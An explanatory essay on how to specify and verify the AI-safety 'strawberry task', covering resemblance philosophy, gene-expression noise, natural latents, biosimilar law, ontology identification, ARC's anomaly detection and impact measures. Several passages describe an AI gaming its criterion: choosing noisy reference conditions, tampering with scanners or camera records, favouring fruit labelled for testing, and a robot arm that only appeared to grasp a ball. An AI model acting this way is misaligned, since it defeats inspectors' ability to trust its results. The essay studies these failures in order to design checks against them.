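The property "exactly one of strawberry and large" cannot be ruled out just for seeming contrived, because a language could have a single word for it. Speakers of that language would have to define "large" as "exactly one of strawberry and that word", which picks out the same two objects in the table. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treated his duckling as the same kind of case as Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue.

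In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022), the philosopher Ben Blumson examined several principled ways to shorten the list of properties. If we keep only predicates that something satisfies, any two objects still share a third of the properties that either one has. If we keep only the most specific predicates, such as "strawberry but not large", each object satisfies just one, and different objects share none. Blumson concludes that degrees of resemblance make sense only if properties are weighted by how natural or important they are.

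Physics supplies a short list of basic properties, such as mass and charge, but Blumson notes that ordinary objects do not typically resemble each other in those respects. The strawberry task also rules out comparing particle by particle, since it requires a match above the level of molecules.

Someone who has decided to compare gene activity still has to choose how to measure the difference, *d*. Suppose a cell has 10, 20 and 30 RNA molecules from three genes. One candidate partner has 20, 40 and 60, and another has 11, 19 and 30. If *d* is one minus the correlation, the first candidate is a perfect match and the second is off by 0.004. If *d* is the sum of the absolute differences in counts, the first is off by 60 molecules and the second by 2.

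All this refutes the idea that "identical" has a meaning of its own that an AI could look up in nature, but it is a weaker objection to a written criterion. Goodman observed that once we name the shared property, the word "similar" becomes superfluous, because we can say that both things have the property. The formula for cellular identity names the properties, so a machine that applies it never has to judge likeness. It remains open whether people must fill in the list and the tolerances from their own interests or could take them from biology or the theory of prediction.

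### Natural variation as the tolerance

Genetically identical cells differ even when they grow side by side. A specification could let partner cells differ by up to that much, so the tolerances would come from measurements of living tissue.

Much of this variation is due to chance, because cells make RNA and protein through chemical reactions that happen at random moments. In the simplest model, molecules appear independently at a steady average rate, and their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If cells have 100 copies of some molecule on average, the standard deviation is 10, so most cells have between 90 and 110.

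The difference between two such cells varies more than either count, with a standard deviation of √(100 + 100), or about 14 molecules. A tolerance of 28 molecules would pass about 95 percent of genetically identical pairs, and a tolerance of 47 would pass about 99.9 percent. A flat tolerance of 5 percent, or 5 molecules, would reject about seven in ten. For a molecule with 10,000 copies per cell, the standard deviation is only 1 percent of the mean, so a tolerance of 5 percent would be generous. The yardstick therefore gives each gene its own tolerance, which is better than guessing a single number for all of them.

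Real cells are often noisier than this. *Stochastic gene expression and its consequences* (Raj and van Oudenaarden, 2008) reviews evidence that many genes switch on and off at random and produce RNA in bursts. If the 100 molecules came in about ten bursts of ten, the number of bursts would vary by about three, and the standard deviation would be roughly 32 molecules instead of 10. So people can't calculate the variation from the average alone and have to measure it.

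*Stochasticity in plant cellular growth and patterning* points out that to measure how much identical systems differ by chance, a researcher must first be sure that they are identical. Elowitz and colleagues (2002), in *Stochastic Gene Expression in a Single Cell*, found a way round this problem in the bacterium *E. coli*. They gave each cell two fluorescent proteins, one cyan and one yellow, controlled by identical promoters, the stretches of DNA that start a gene's activity. Because both genes were in the same surroundings, any difference between the two colours within a cell came from chance events in the expression of the genes themselves, which Elowitz and colleagues called intrinsic noise. Variation that both colours shared from cell to cell was extrinsic noise, caused by differences in other components of the cell.

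They defined noise as the standard deviation divided by the mean, and total noise is the square root of the sum of the squares of intrinsic and extrinsic noise. In one of the least noisy strains, intrinsic noise was 5.5 percent and extrinsic noise 5.4 percent, for a total of √(5.5² + 5.4²), or 7.7 percent. In another strain, a repressor protein kept the genes almost entirely switched off, and total noise was 41 percent. It fell to about 12 percent when the researchers added a chemical that disabled the repressor.

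"The same conditions" therefore does not set a tolerance until someone names the conditions. An AI free to choose them could grow its reference cells in whatever way made them vary most, then use the loose tolerances that resulted. The specification has to fix the temperature, light, nutrients and age of the reference tissue, as laboratory protocols routinely do.

The specification also has to set tolerances for each cell type separately. Schultheiß Araújo, Pietsch and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic gene expression in Arabidopsis thaliana*, used the two-colour method in thale cress and found a median extrinsic noise of 16.6 in the cells around leaf pores and 53.1 in cells of the seedling stem. A tolerance taken from the stem would be about three times too wide for the pore cells. Comparable figures for strawberry flesh would need a new experiment, but there is no obvious reason it could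 not be done.

The criterion has a more serious gap when small differences all go in the same direction. Suppose every cell in one fruit has 110 copies of a protein and its partner in the other has 100. Each difference is well within natural variation, but chance would almost never produce such a fruit. The average over 10,000 independent cells has a standard deviation of only 0.1 molecules, so an average of 110 is 100 standard deviations too high. Kong, Rusnak and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic gene expression in auxin signaling in the floral meristem*, propose that plants benefit from this kind of averaging. In very young flower buds of thale cress, they found that the patches responding strongly to the hormone auxin varied in position from bud to bud. In slightly older buds, the patches were always in the four places where sepals would form, although single cells remained noisy. The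 criterion can cover systematic shifts by setting a tolerance for tissue averages as well as one for cells.

The yardstick also depends on the unit being compared. If the criterion allowed as much variation as there is between whole fruits from cloned plants, almost any two ripe berries from one plant would pass, and the task would need no biotechnology. The words "down to the cellular level" make the cell the unit. But then the yardstick covers only differences between cells. It can't provide a tolerance for their positions, because the cells of two ordinary berries have no natural correspondence that would let anyone measure differences in position.

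People still have to decide what share of natural pairs should pass, such as 95 or 99.9 percent. They could choose either figure without considering what strawberries are for. But natural variation gives no reason to think that the differences it allows are unimportant, even to the plant.

### Biological function as the tolerance

Kong and colleagues mention a case in which such differences greatly affect the plant. In the outer skin of thale cress sepals, random fluctuations in a regulatory protein called ATML1 determine which cells become giant cells. The difference between two young cells could be well within natural variation, yet one could become a giant cell and the other stay small.

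This suggests a different rule: two cells match if they go on to do the same things. The fruits must grow and ripen in step and respond alike to the same stimuli, such as cold, light or a wound. Tolerances for molecules then follow from tolerances for behaviour. If a cell changes its fate when some protein exceeds 120 copies, a difference between 100 and 110 is harmless while a difference between 118 and 122 is not. (A real threshold would be less sharp, and the criterion would have to compare probabilities.)

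Botanists already have many of the terms needed for such a test. *Cytokinin Oxidase/Dehydrogenase 1 (FvCKX1) Coordinates Receptacle Growth and Achene Maturation in Strawberry* divides the fruit's development into 12 stages. The achenes grow fastest in the first four, while the flesh grows fastest around the start of ripening and later softens. A specification could require two fruits to reach each stage within an hour of each other, with the same size and firmness.

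This test needs no model of people if it comes with a list of stimuli and responses, but the list brings back Goodman's problem. A strawberry also responds to being frozen, dropped, soaked in vinegar or chewed, and in each case one could measure hundreds of things. A fruit containing an unusual toxin might grow and ripen exactly like its partner, and the difference would appear only if someone had thought to include a test for it.

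If the list were limited to what the fruit evolved to do, a wild strawberry's colour, scent and sugar would count because they attract animals that eat it and spread its seeds. For the garden strawberry, the list would also depend on what people wanted, since they have done much of the selecting. *Integrative transcriptomics and phenotyping uncover genetic networks controlling fruit quality* names firmness and sweetness as the two key quality traits because commercial and consumer appeal largely depends on them. A human-blind AI could measure both with a pressure gauge and a sugar meter, but if it were told to work out for itself what a garden strawberry is for, it would have to study the people who buy them.

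### Concepts that any good predictor would form

Perhaps the right respects are the ones any capable mind would use to predict the world. This idea is called the natural abstraction hypothesis, and its best-known advocate is the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he writes that if it holds, most human concepts can be translated faithfully into a strong AI's internal concepts without the translation becoming extremely long. If "the same kind of cell" is such a concept, an AI that knew only biology would classify cells in much the same way people do, so people would not have to impose their own classification.

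Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give this hope a mathematical form. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X₁* and *X₂*, but may explain them by different hidden variables, or latents. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation:* given Λ, the two parts are independent, so *P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)*.
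- *Redundancy:* each part alone is enough to determine Λ. In the approximate version, the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing either part is small.

Temperature is the main example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring any moderately large chunk gives nearly the same temperature, which satisfies redundancy. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motion of molecules in one chunk gives practically no further information about a distant chunk, which satisfies mediation.

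Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent Λ is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob could use that explains everything the two parts have in common. Each part determines Λ, so Λ is information that the parts share. Bob's latent explains everything they share, so it must determine Λ as well. The converse also holds, because Bob could use *X₁* or *X₂* as his latent. Alice can therefore be certain of a translation only if each part determines her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

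The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about which side won the first is 0.058 bits, where a fair coin flip has an uncertainty of one bit. By the theorem, someone who knows only the bias can tell which side won the first batch with an uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

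Suppose the two parts are gene readings from separate patches of ripe flesh in one strawberry. We can infer the variety and stage of ripeness from either patch. Once we know those, a random surplus of some RNA in one patch does little to help us predict the other, so variety and ripeness are plausible natural latents. But two ordinary supermarket strawberries can share both without matching cell by cell. The redundancy requirement also excludes anything found in only one patch. A few poisoned cells in one patch would leave no trace in the other, so comparing natural latents between patches would miss them.

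One can instead look for natural latents within a single cell by comparing the cell now with itself some time later. Wentworth and Lorell show in outline that whatever persists over the interval is approximately a natural latent if everything else has been thoroughly scrambled. This would separate a cell's lasting condition, which partner cells must share, from passing noise, which the criterion can leave out.

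But the answer depends on the interval between readings. In bacteria, according to measurements cited by Raj and van Oudenaarden, intrinsic fluctuations fade within about 9 minutes and extrinsic ones last about 40. Much of the extrinsic variation would still count as part of the cell's condition if the readings were 20 minutes apart, but it would count as noise if they were several hours apart. At an intermediate interval, only some of it would have faded, and there may be no good natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents do not always exist.

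The theorem also assumes that the agents already agree on how to divide the world into parts, and a different division can produce different latents. It proves that Bob could compute Λ from what he has, but not that he has a separate concept for it. Finding such a concept inside an actual AI is a further problem. Wentworth and Lorell expect that many kinds of minds will often converge on natural latents, because these are compact and robust to errors in single observations, but they don't present this as a theorem.

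Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right at perhaps 10 to 20 percent. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he expects an AI's concepts to line up noticeably with ours where they serve only to predict the natural world, and he would not be surprised to find that it has distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects more divergence in concepts about what one can do with things, and the most in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. When another participant asked for examples, an answer listed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective and "apple" and "gluon" as not.

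On that division, the strawberry task is a favourable case, because "conducting cell" and "ripe" seem much closer to "apple" than to "appealing", and an AI could share them even on Yudkowsky's view. "Close enough to count as the same" is less promising, because what counts as close enough depends on how someone will use the match. Natural latents could therefore identify many of the respects in which the two strawberries must match, but they do not set a particular tolerance for each one.

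### How the law defines a matching medicine

Drug regulators face a practical version of the same problem. Biological medicines, such as insulin and antibodies, come from living cells, and their molecules can be so large and variable that even two batches from the same factory differ slightly. A competitor cannot make an exact copy, so in 2010 the US Congress created a category called biosimilars. A biosimilar must be "highly similar" to the original medicine "notwithstanding minor differences in clinically inactive components", and there must be "no clinically meaningful differences" between the two in safety, purity and potency.

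The requirement of high similarity is mostly a matter of measurement. Laboratories compare the protein's amino acid sequence, the sugars attached to it, its folding and how strongly it binds to its target. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a numerical rule for the most critical properties, which let average values differ by up to 1.5 times the standard deviation among batches of the original. If the potency of those batches had a standard deviation of 4 units, the margin would be 6 units in either direction, and the data would have to show with reasonable confidence that the true difference lay within it. The rule used natural variation as the tolerance, with batches in place of cells. The FDA withdrew the proposal in 2018 after criticism of its statistical approach, but variation between batches remains a standard point of comparison.

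Both halves of the definition depend on effects on patients. A difference is "clinically meaningful" only if it could affect someone's treatment. The other half seems technical, but a laboratory cannot tell from a chemical analysis alone that a component is "clinically inactive". In its proposal, the FDA likewise ranked properties by their likely effect on patients before assigning any statistical test. A change in a sugar that alters how an antibody kills tumour cells gets close scrutiny, while an equally large change elsewhere on the molecule may not.

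A 1998 change to the anaemia drug Eprex shows why the law requires more than measurement. The manufacturer replaced one stabilising ingredient with another but did not change the active protein, so a comparison limited to that protein could have found a perfect match. Over the next few years, some patients developed antibodies against the drug that also blocked the hormone their own bodies made, and they almost stopped making red blood cells. Researchers still disagree about exactly how the new formulation contributed.

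### What a fixed list of numbers settles

The law still refers to patients because a medicine's purpose is not part of the comparison of measured properties. If the measured properties match and patients still get sick, the copy has failed. For such a product, whether a fixed list of numbers is adequate depends on which properties it covers, and each new case like Eprex may require another entry.

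The strawberry task has no comparable purpose. It is meant to show that an AI can meet a demanding standard its makers chose in advance, and nobody's health depends on whether the tolerance for cell volume is 5 percent or 6. Two laboratories might write different lists of tolerances, and a pair of strawberries might pass one and fail the other. No further fact would make one list right, but there would still be a definite answer about whether the AI had met the list it was given.

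"Identical down to the cellular level" is therefore left mainly with dependence of choice. Biology can supply most of what the specification needs, including cell types that a good predictor would probably recognise, a measured amount of noise for each gene, and stages of growth to compare. People still have to choose the reference conditions, the interval that separates lasting states from noise, the share of natural pairs that should pass, and the tolerance for position. Once these choices are fixed in a list, the AI can apply the numbers without knowing what people care about, which removes any dependence of content. Goodman's objection that importance shifts with context also loses its force, since the list stays the same when the context changes. Fixing the numbers does no harm because, unlike a room temperature set at 21 degrees, they don't have to track anyone's comfort.

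The AI may still leave large differences in anything that nobody listed. A catch-all rule can limit these by requiring that any other quantity the inspectors can measure also differ by no more than it does between genetically identical cells under the reference conditions. The rule would still miss some differences, but by themselves they would only make the match less impressive.

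## Connecting the criterion to actual cells and checking the result

The formula for cellular identity takes cells as its inputs. An AI can use it only if something in the AI's model of the world corresponds to each cell, and the model may contain nothing labelled "cell". It might represent the fruit as quantum fields, as a grid of densities, or as thousands of learned numbers with no obvious meaning. AI safety researchers call the difficulty of making a goal refer to the right things in such a model the ontology identification problem. (An ontology, in this sense, is the list of basic things that a model contains.)

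### Carbon atoms and strawberry cells

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates the difficulty with the example of an AI that has unlimited computing power and tries to make as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If programmers who know only the physics of 1900 build the AI so that it considers only hypotheses in which the universe is made of indivisible atoms, this definition works for every hypothesis it considers.

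Experiments soon reveal nuclear and quantum effects. The AI can't conclude that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, because its programmers left out all such hypotheses. The simplest remaining hypothesis is a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the AI's camera. The AI then tries to increase the amount of diamond outside that imaginary computer, and its effects on our universe are hard to predict.

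This trouble can arise because the programmers don't know what the world is ultimately made of, or because they don't know how the AI represents it. Strawberry cells mostly avoid the first problem, since the criterion never mentions quarks and discovering something beneath them wouldn't move any cell walls. The second problem remains, because even an AI with perfectly correct physics may store the fruit in a form its builders can't read, and may change that form whenever it finds a more efficient one. Arbital expects this to happen long before an AI discovers new physics.

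Describing things at a finer level also creates borderline cases. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, and a definition that treats atoms as indivisible does not settle whether it counts as carbon. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, where any answer in terms of brain parts is also a decision about whom to care about. Strawberries have borderline cases too, because a dividing cell can have two nuclei before a wall separates them, but choosing a rule such as "count two cells once the new wall is complete" is not a morally important decision.

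A commenter on the entry argued that the diamond problem arises only because the programmers wrote the goal directly in terms of the model's basic parts. According to the commenter, whatever procedure taught the AI to recognise a programmer under the old physics could teach it again under the new physics. The reply is reasonable, but it relies entirely on the learning procedure.

### Showing the AI a strawberry

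The simplest procedure is to show the AI examples. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), Yudkowsky points out that an AI with a webcam receives only pixels, but its teachers want it to learn about the object that caused them. If it learns the pattern of pixels instead, it can reach its goal by putting a picture in front of the camera.

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) shows how labels from people make this harder. In its example, one person puts objects on a pedestal, and a second, User2, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. A chain of causes runs from the strawberry through User2's eyes and judgement to the button. The teachers mean the strawberry, but the later links in the chain predict the labels better. If User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, the label is explained by pressure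 on the button, not by any fact about strawberries. The best possible fit to the labels is therefore "whatever presses the button". Letting the AI experiment only strengthens the mistake, because it gets a positive label when it presses the button itself.

A human-blind AI has some protection, because it can't form a detailed concept of whatever makes User2 believe she sees a strawberry. But it could still form the concept "whatever closes this switch", which takes only ordinary engineering. Yudkowsky also warns that a sufficiently complicated concept of the object's own properties could contain a hidden model of User2. As a remedy, he considers capping the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI has learned it well enough. He also considers having the AI stay close to its examples, down to buying the same brand from the same supermarket, but this would rule out the new biotechnology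 that the strawberry task calls for.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), objected to this way of dividing up the problem. He thought it would be hard to tell which of these problems are real, or even to distinguish them, until someone specified what goals and concepts are and roughly what the whole system looks like. Yudkowsky replied that the questions have obvious formulations for an AI with unlimited computing power. A concept sorts states of the world into positive and negative cases, and a goal concept picks out the states the AI tries to bring about. He granted that a separate goal is harder to find in a modern neural network trained by reinforcement.

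His definition is clear enough for writing a specification, but it does little to provide the model of the system that Christiano asked for. Today's leading systems are trained networks, with no obvious place to insert a formula about cells. ARC's proposal starts from the network's predictions instead.

### Finding a glider without knowing what it is

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through the proposal in a toy universe. The game of life is an infinite grid of squares, each full or empty, that changes in steps. A full square stays full only if two or three of its eight neighbours are full, and an empty one fills only if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five full squares that reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal.

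Some scientists observe this universe through two sensors, A and B, which are 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each fires when its square is full. The scientists don't know the rules and have never seen a glider. Suppose each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 percent of steps, but the scientists see this on 0.01 percent, a hundred times as often. They guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider.

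They then train a model to predict the sensor readings. The model happens to work by filling 10 percent of the squares in a large grid at random, running the rules for 1,000 steps and reading off the two squares. ARC's method is to look inside this model to find out why A and B fire together so often.

A crude argument treats every square as independent of the others. It predicts no link between the sensors, so it cannot explain the extra firings. A better argument follows particular events. The five squares of a glider appear by chance at the start with a probability of about 0.004 percent per square. The space ahead is usually empty, so the glider passes A and then, 4 × 25 = 100 steps later, B. This predicts the pattern on about 0.004 percent of steps, which is 40 times the rate expected from coincidence. The prediction is still too low, partly because it leaves out gliders that form later.

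The explanation can also be used as a detector. When A and B fire in a new case, a program checks whether the events in the explanation happened in the model, meaning that the five squares appeared and the way was clear. The scientists don't have to understand the explanation or know that a glider has five squares.

This is more complicated when the link between the sensors has more than one cause. Suppose gliders explain 99.99 percent of the link and another pattern, the acorn, explains the rest. ARC would search for any explanation that accounts for at least 99.9 percent of the link in the training data but does not cover the new case. An explanation that leaves out acorns still accounts for 99.99 percent, so the detector flags a firing caused by an acorn as possibly not a glider. An explanation that leaves out gliders would account for only 0.01 percent, so the detector does not flag ordinary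 gliders.

The same rule rejects real gliders made by a "glider gun", a pattern that emits gliders one after another, because the explanation refers to gliders that formed by chance at the start. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of both firings, which would be the glider itself, however it arose. The method could also flag every new case, because each has some rare feature and the search could pick an explanation that applies only when that feature is absent. ARC hoped that the structure of a good argument would prevent this, but wrote that it was not sure the proposal would work.

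### From gliders to strawberries

ARC expects the method to work just as well for finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum field theory, because it doesn't rely on gliders being made of squares. It starts with observations that occur together and looks for the reason in whatever the model computes. A strawberry's shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour occur together far more often than they would by chance. An object on the plate counts as a strawberry if every explanation that accounts for 99.9999 percent of this correlation also covers the object.

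One could try the same with cells. Under a microscope, a closed wall, a nucleus inside it and a change in gene activity at its edge tend to occur together, and their common cause is a cell. But someone would have to choose the observations and the threshold, which would only make the criterion depend on more choices.

*Finding gliders in the game of life* classifies some difficult cases in ways that are awkward for the strawberry task. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field counts, but a laboratory imitation doesn't. An atom-for-atom replica doesn't count either, because its properties occur together as a result of the copying machine rather than for the usual reason. Even a berry from a plant grown from a synthetic copy of a strawberry's genome doesn't count.

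ARC came to regard this as correct. It compares the case to that of a person who asks an AI for transport and would not accept being killed and replaced with a perfect copy at the destination. But the strawberry task practically requires fruit with an unusual history. On ARC's account, a copy could match a real strawberry cell for cell and still not be one. A cell that a machine had assembled from molecules would presumably not count as a "cell" either, while one that had divided from an ordinary strawberry cell would be more likely to count. A specification that ignores history would have to use written tests for the fruit instead. ARC says only that its approach could define "identical down to the cellular level", and that doing so would be more complicated and less interesting than defining a real strawberry.

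The preference for an ordinary history comes from what people care about, so the method may bring in human values unnoticed. *Implications of automated ontology identification* presents this as a puzzle. If a method can learn a concept from a narrow set of objective answers, and the concept requires an understanding of our values, where did the information about our values come from? The puzzle is serious for a concept such as "the person is safe" but much less so for "cell", because telling cells from other things takes only biology.

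### What had come of the idea by 2026

The glider detector is still only an idea. One of ARC's researchers wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned this kind of detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. ARC had mostly put it aside to work on an earlier step, explaining why a network performs well at all.

There has been progress on that step for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a way to calculate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple type of neural network, with less computing than running it on many inputs. The method has good guarantees only before training, and a network that had learned to recognise cells would have a lot of structure added by training.

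Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He still believes that explaining regularities will help to define goals by their causes, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, he says ARC used to expect that it would have to accept some things a chess network has learned, such as the value of a queen, as brute facts. It now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, which would make a failure easier to recognise.

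Other researchers have built detectors that work on existing networks. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, detectors that use a model's internal features did well on some tasks, but none was effective on all of them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how far each new case depends on the same network parameters as a set of trusted examples. Both methods look for unusual processing, and the strawberry task would involve a lot of it, because a fruit made with newly invented biotechnology is new in almost every respect. A former ARC researcher expects such detectors to give constant false alarms when events are new but harmless.

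### A match, a reported match and a satisfied inspector

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* separates a diamond that is actually in a vault from one that only appears on the vault's cameras. The strawberry task needs the same distinction, with one more step because people read the instruments. An AI could aim at any of these:

- the cells match
- the instruments report that the cells match
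- an inspector is satisfied that the cells match

Whether the cells match depends only on the two fruits. The instrument readings also depend on the machines, so an AI whose target is matching readings could recalibrate a scanner or feed it the same file twice. That would be a serious failure, but the target still doesn't involve a person. Only the inspector's satisfaction depends on a person, including how much she knows, how tired she is and what she hopes to get from the match. A human-blind AI could not work towards satisfying her without the model of humans that its designers left out.

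A target that leaves people out can therefore still be the wrong target. An AI that aims for a favourable report has a reason to keep a scanner fault that an AI aiming for matching cells would have a reason to repair. An AI can also mislead people without having a model of them. *Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) describes a robot arm that OpenAI trained to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Its training had favoured whatever looked right, and Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that this pressure would remain without human models.

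### What instruments can measure in a fruit

No current instrument can apply the whole formula to a strawberry. X-ray imaging comes closest to measuring the cells' shapes and positions without cutting the fruit. *Nondestructive 3D phenotyping method of passion fruit based on X-ray micro-computed tomography* describes scans of intact passion fruit that took about five minutes each and produced slices of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. If a strawberry 4 centimetres across filled the width of such a slice, each pixel would cover 20 micrometres, and an average flesh cell would be about 11 pixels wide.

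The bigger obstacle is low contrast, because density barely differs where two plant cells touch. An X-ray image therefore shows a cell's outline only where the cell borders an air space. Van Doorselaer, Verboven and Nicolai trained neural networks to fill in the missing outlines in small samples of apple and pear (*Automatic 3D cell segmentation of fruit parenchyma tissue from X-ray micro CT*, 2024). On an index of overlap with the true cells, where 1 is perfect, their best model scored 0.86 for apple and 0.73 for pear, compared with 0.73 and 0.67 for an older method. Apple was easier because air spaces made up 16 to 27 percent of its volume, but 3 to 5 percent of pear's.

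A cell with an overlap of 0.86 could have a measured volume 14 percent too small, well outside the 5 percent tolerance in the five-cell example. Mistakes about where one cell ends are worse. *Topology-aware few-shot segmentation improves rice leaf-cell boundary and count fidelity* notes that a single wrong merge or split can distort cell counts, shapes and neighbourhoods at once. Under the contact rule, each such error also counts against the neighbouring cells.

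Better images usually require treating the tissue. Van Doorselaer and colleagues describe the stains that make cell walls visible to X-rays as invasive. Researchers have also mapped whole plant organs cell by cell in three dimensions, but *A deep learning-based toolkit for 3D nuclei segmentation and quantitative analysis* explains that these maps come especially from tissue that has been chemically fixed and made transparent.

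Gene activity is harder still to measure in place. *Unlocking the full potential of spatial omics in plants* (Jhu, Minne and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available methods. Some can cover all genes by capturing RNA from a thin slice of tissue on a chip, with capture spots ranging from 55 micrometres down to about half a micrometre. *Spatial omics in the AI era* gives the usual width of a plant cell as 10 to 20 micrometres, so a large spot mixes several cells. A strawberry's flesh cells are more than 200 micrometres wide and would often contain a whole spot, but its small conducting and embryo cells would be mixed together. Finer spots don't fully solve this, because each captures little RNA and RNA drifts sideways before the chip captures it. Jhu and colleagues say many plant results described as single-cell are composites of several cells.

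Other methods make individual RNA molecules glow under a microscope and locate them to within a fraction of a micrometre. They cover only genes that researchers choose in advance. The largest custom set in the review has 960 genes, less than 3 percent of the 36,173 in the woodland strawberry atlas. Choosing a useful set also requires knowing which genes mark which cells, and this knowledge is limited for strawberry fruit.

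Nearly all these methods start by freezing or fixing the tissue and cutting it up. At a typical thickness of 10 micrometres, a strawberry 3 centimetres long would make 3,000 slices, and a single flesh cell would be spread over about 20 of them. Ice crystals can distort watery tissue when it freezes too slowly. *Genome-wide discovery and characterization of terpene synthases contributing to strawberry aroma metabolism* describes slicing strawberries at harvest and freezing them in liquid nitrogen. With present methods, fully checking the two strawberries would destroy both.

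### Checking fruit that has to stay whole

Inspectors could test a small sample of cells. Suppose that 1 percent of the cells mismatch and that the test wrongly rejects one good cell in a thousand. Among 2,000 cells chosen at random, the inspectors should see about 22 failures, compared with about 2 in a perfect pair. This difference is easy to detect, even though 2,000 cells are only 0.06 percent of a fruit with 3.3 million. But the sample would have an 89 percent chance of missing a single bad spot of 200 cells. Removing cells also damages the fruit, although taking partner cells from both strawberries would leave matching holes.

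ARC's researcher cautions that samples are a safe guide to nature because nobody has optimised it to fool us, but training may have optimised an AI to do so. A fruit made by an AI could resemble either case. If inspectors choose the positions to check at random after both fruits are finished, their estimate of the overall share of mismatches is sound whatever the AI was trying to do, though they can still miss small bad spots.

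The inspectors could destroy a third strawberry and leave the other two untouched, but they would need something to compare its complete map with. The AI could supply a plan listing every cell, and the inspectors could check the third fruit against it. The tolerances would then have to be about half as large, because permitted differences can add up, as they do in a copy of a copy.

The inspectors would also rely on the AI to have made all three fruits equally well. If one is defective and the inspectors destroy one at random, the defective fruit has a two in three chance of ending up on the plate. If the AI makes 20 fruits and the inspectors destroy 18, the chance falls to one in ten. The inspectors have to choose at random, after all the fruits are made, since even an AI that knows nothing about people could take more care over a fruit labelled "for testing".

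If an AI grows two strawberries under constant imaging, as in the scheme that triggers each division with light, the images could show where each cell came from and which cells it touches. This record would be about the actual pair on the plate. ARC has a similar idea for neural networks. It wants to watch a network's structure form during training, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

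Such a record also helps distinguish real mismatches from faulty readings. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) formally distinguishes mechanistic anomalies, which change how a quantity comes about and can affect everything that depends on it, from measurement anomalies, which change only the reading. When a division is missing from the record, later images will show too few descendants if the cell skipped it, but the expected number if the camera missed it.

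The record would contain little about gene activity, so the inspectors would still want to destructively test some extra fruits made the same way. An AI that controlled the cameras could also falsify the record by producing two false histories that agree in every image. The inspectors therefore need cameras that the AI cannot alter, and the specification has to forbid the AI from trying to alter them.

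## Measuring side effects without listing what people value

Unlike a ban on tampering with cameras, "do nothing else" has to cover every unwanted act, including those nobody has thought of. A list of forbidden effects, such as theft, poisoned groundwater and the building of a second AI, could miss harms that the AI becomes able to cause as it gains new abilities. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) uses the strawberry task to introduce another approach, in which the AI achieves its goal while changing as little else as possible. This approach needs an impact measure, a formula that scores how far an action moves the world from some baseline.

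"Change little" may be a simpler idea than "avoid bad changes". Deciding whether a change is bad can require knowing almost anything people care about, while the size of a change might be definable in purely physical terms. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, enchanted brooms keep pouring water into a full cauldron until the house floods. An AI that filled the cauldron with the least possible disturbance would avoid the flood without knowing that people dislike flooded houses. If such a definition works, even a human-blind AI could follow the instruction to change little.

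Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the AI's total score as

*U = u − μR*

Here *u* is the AI's success at the task, *R* is its impact, and *μ* sets how much impact counts against success. Success has an upper limit but impact does not, so no amount of success can outweigh unlimited disruption. The difficulty is defining *R*.

### Adding up displaced atoms

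The plainest physical definition compares the positions of atoms. People choose a null action, such as sending no commands to any machine. For each atom *i*, let *xᵢ(π)* be its position at some later time if the AI follows plan *π*, and *xᵢ(∅)* its position if the AI takes the null action. The impact is the expected displacement, summed over all atoms:

*R(π) = Σᵢ E|xᵢ(π) − xᵢ(∅)|*

The formula doesn't refer to anyone's wishes. But Yudkowsky, who considered this kind of measure, points out that every act moves every particle. Even a twitch of the thumb slightly changes the gravitational pull on atoms on the far side of the galaxy. The weather amplifies such small differences until, after some months, nearly every molecule of air is somewhere other than where it would have been.

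A rough calculation shows how badly this distorts the score. If we weight atoms by mass, moving two 20-gram strawberries one metre adds 0.04 kilogram-metres. The atmosphere has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, so if its molecules end up an average of 5,000 kilometres from where they started, they add about 2.5 × 10²⁵. Moving all 8 billion human bodies in a straight line to the opposite side of the Earth would add only about 6 × 10¹⁸, roughly a four-millionth of what the atmosphere adds.

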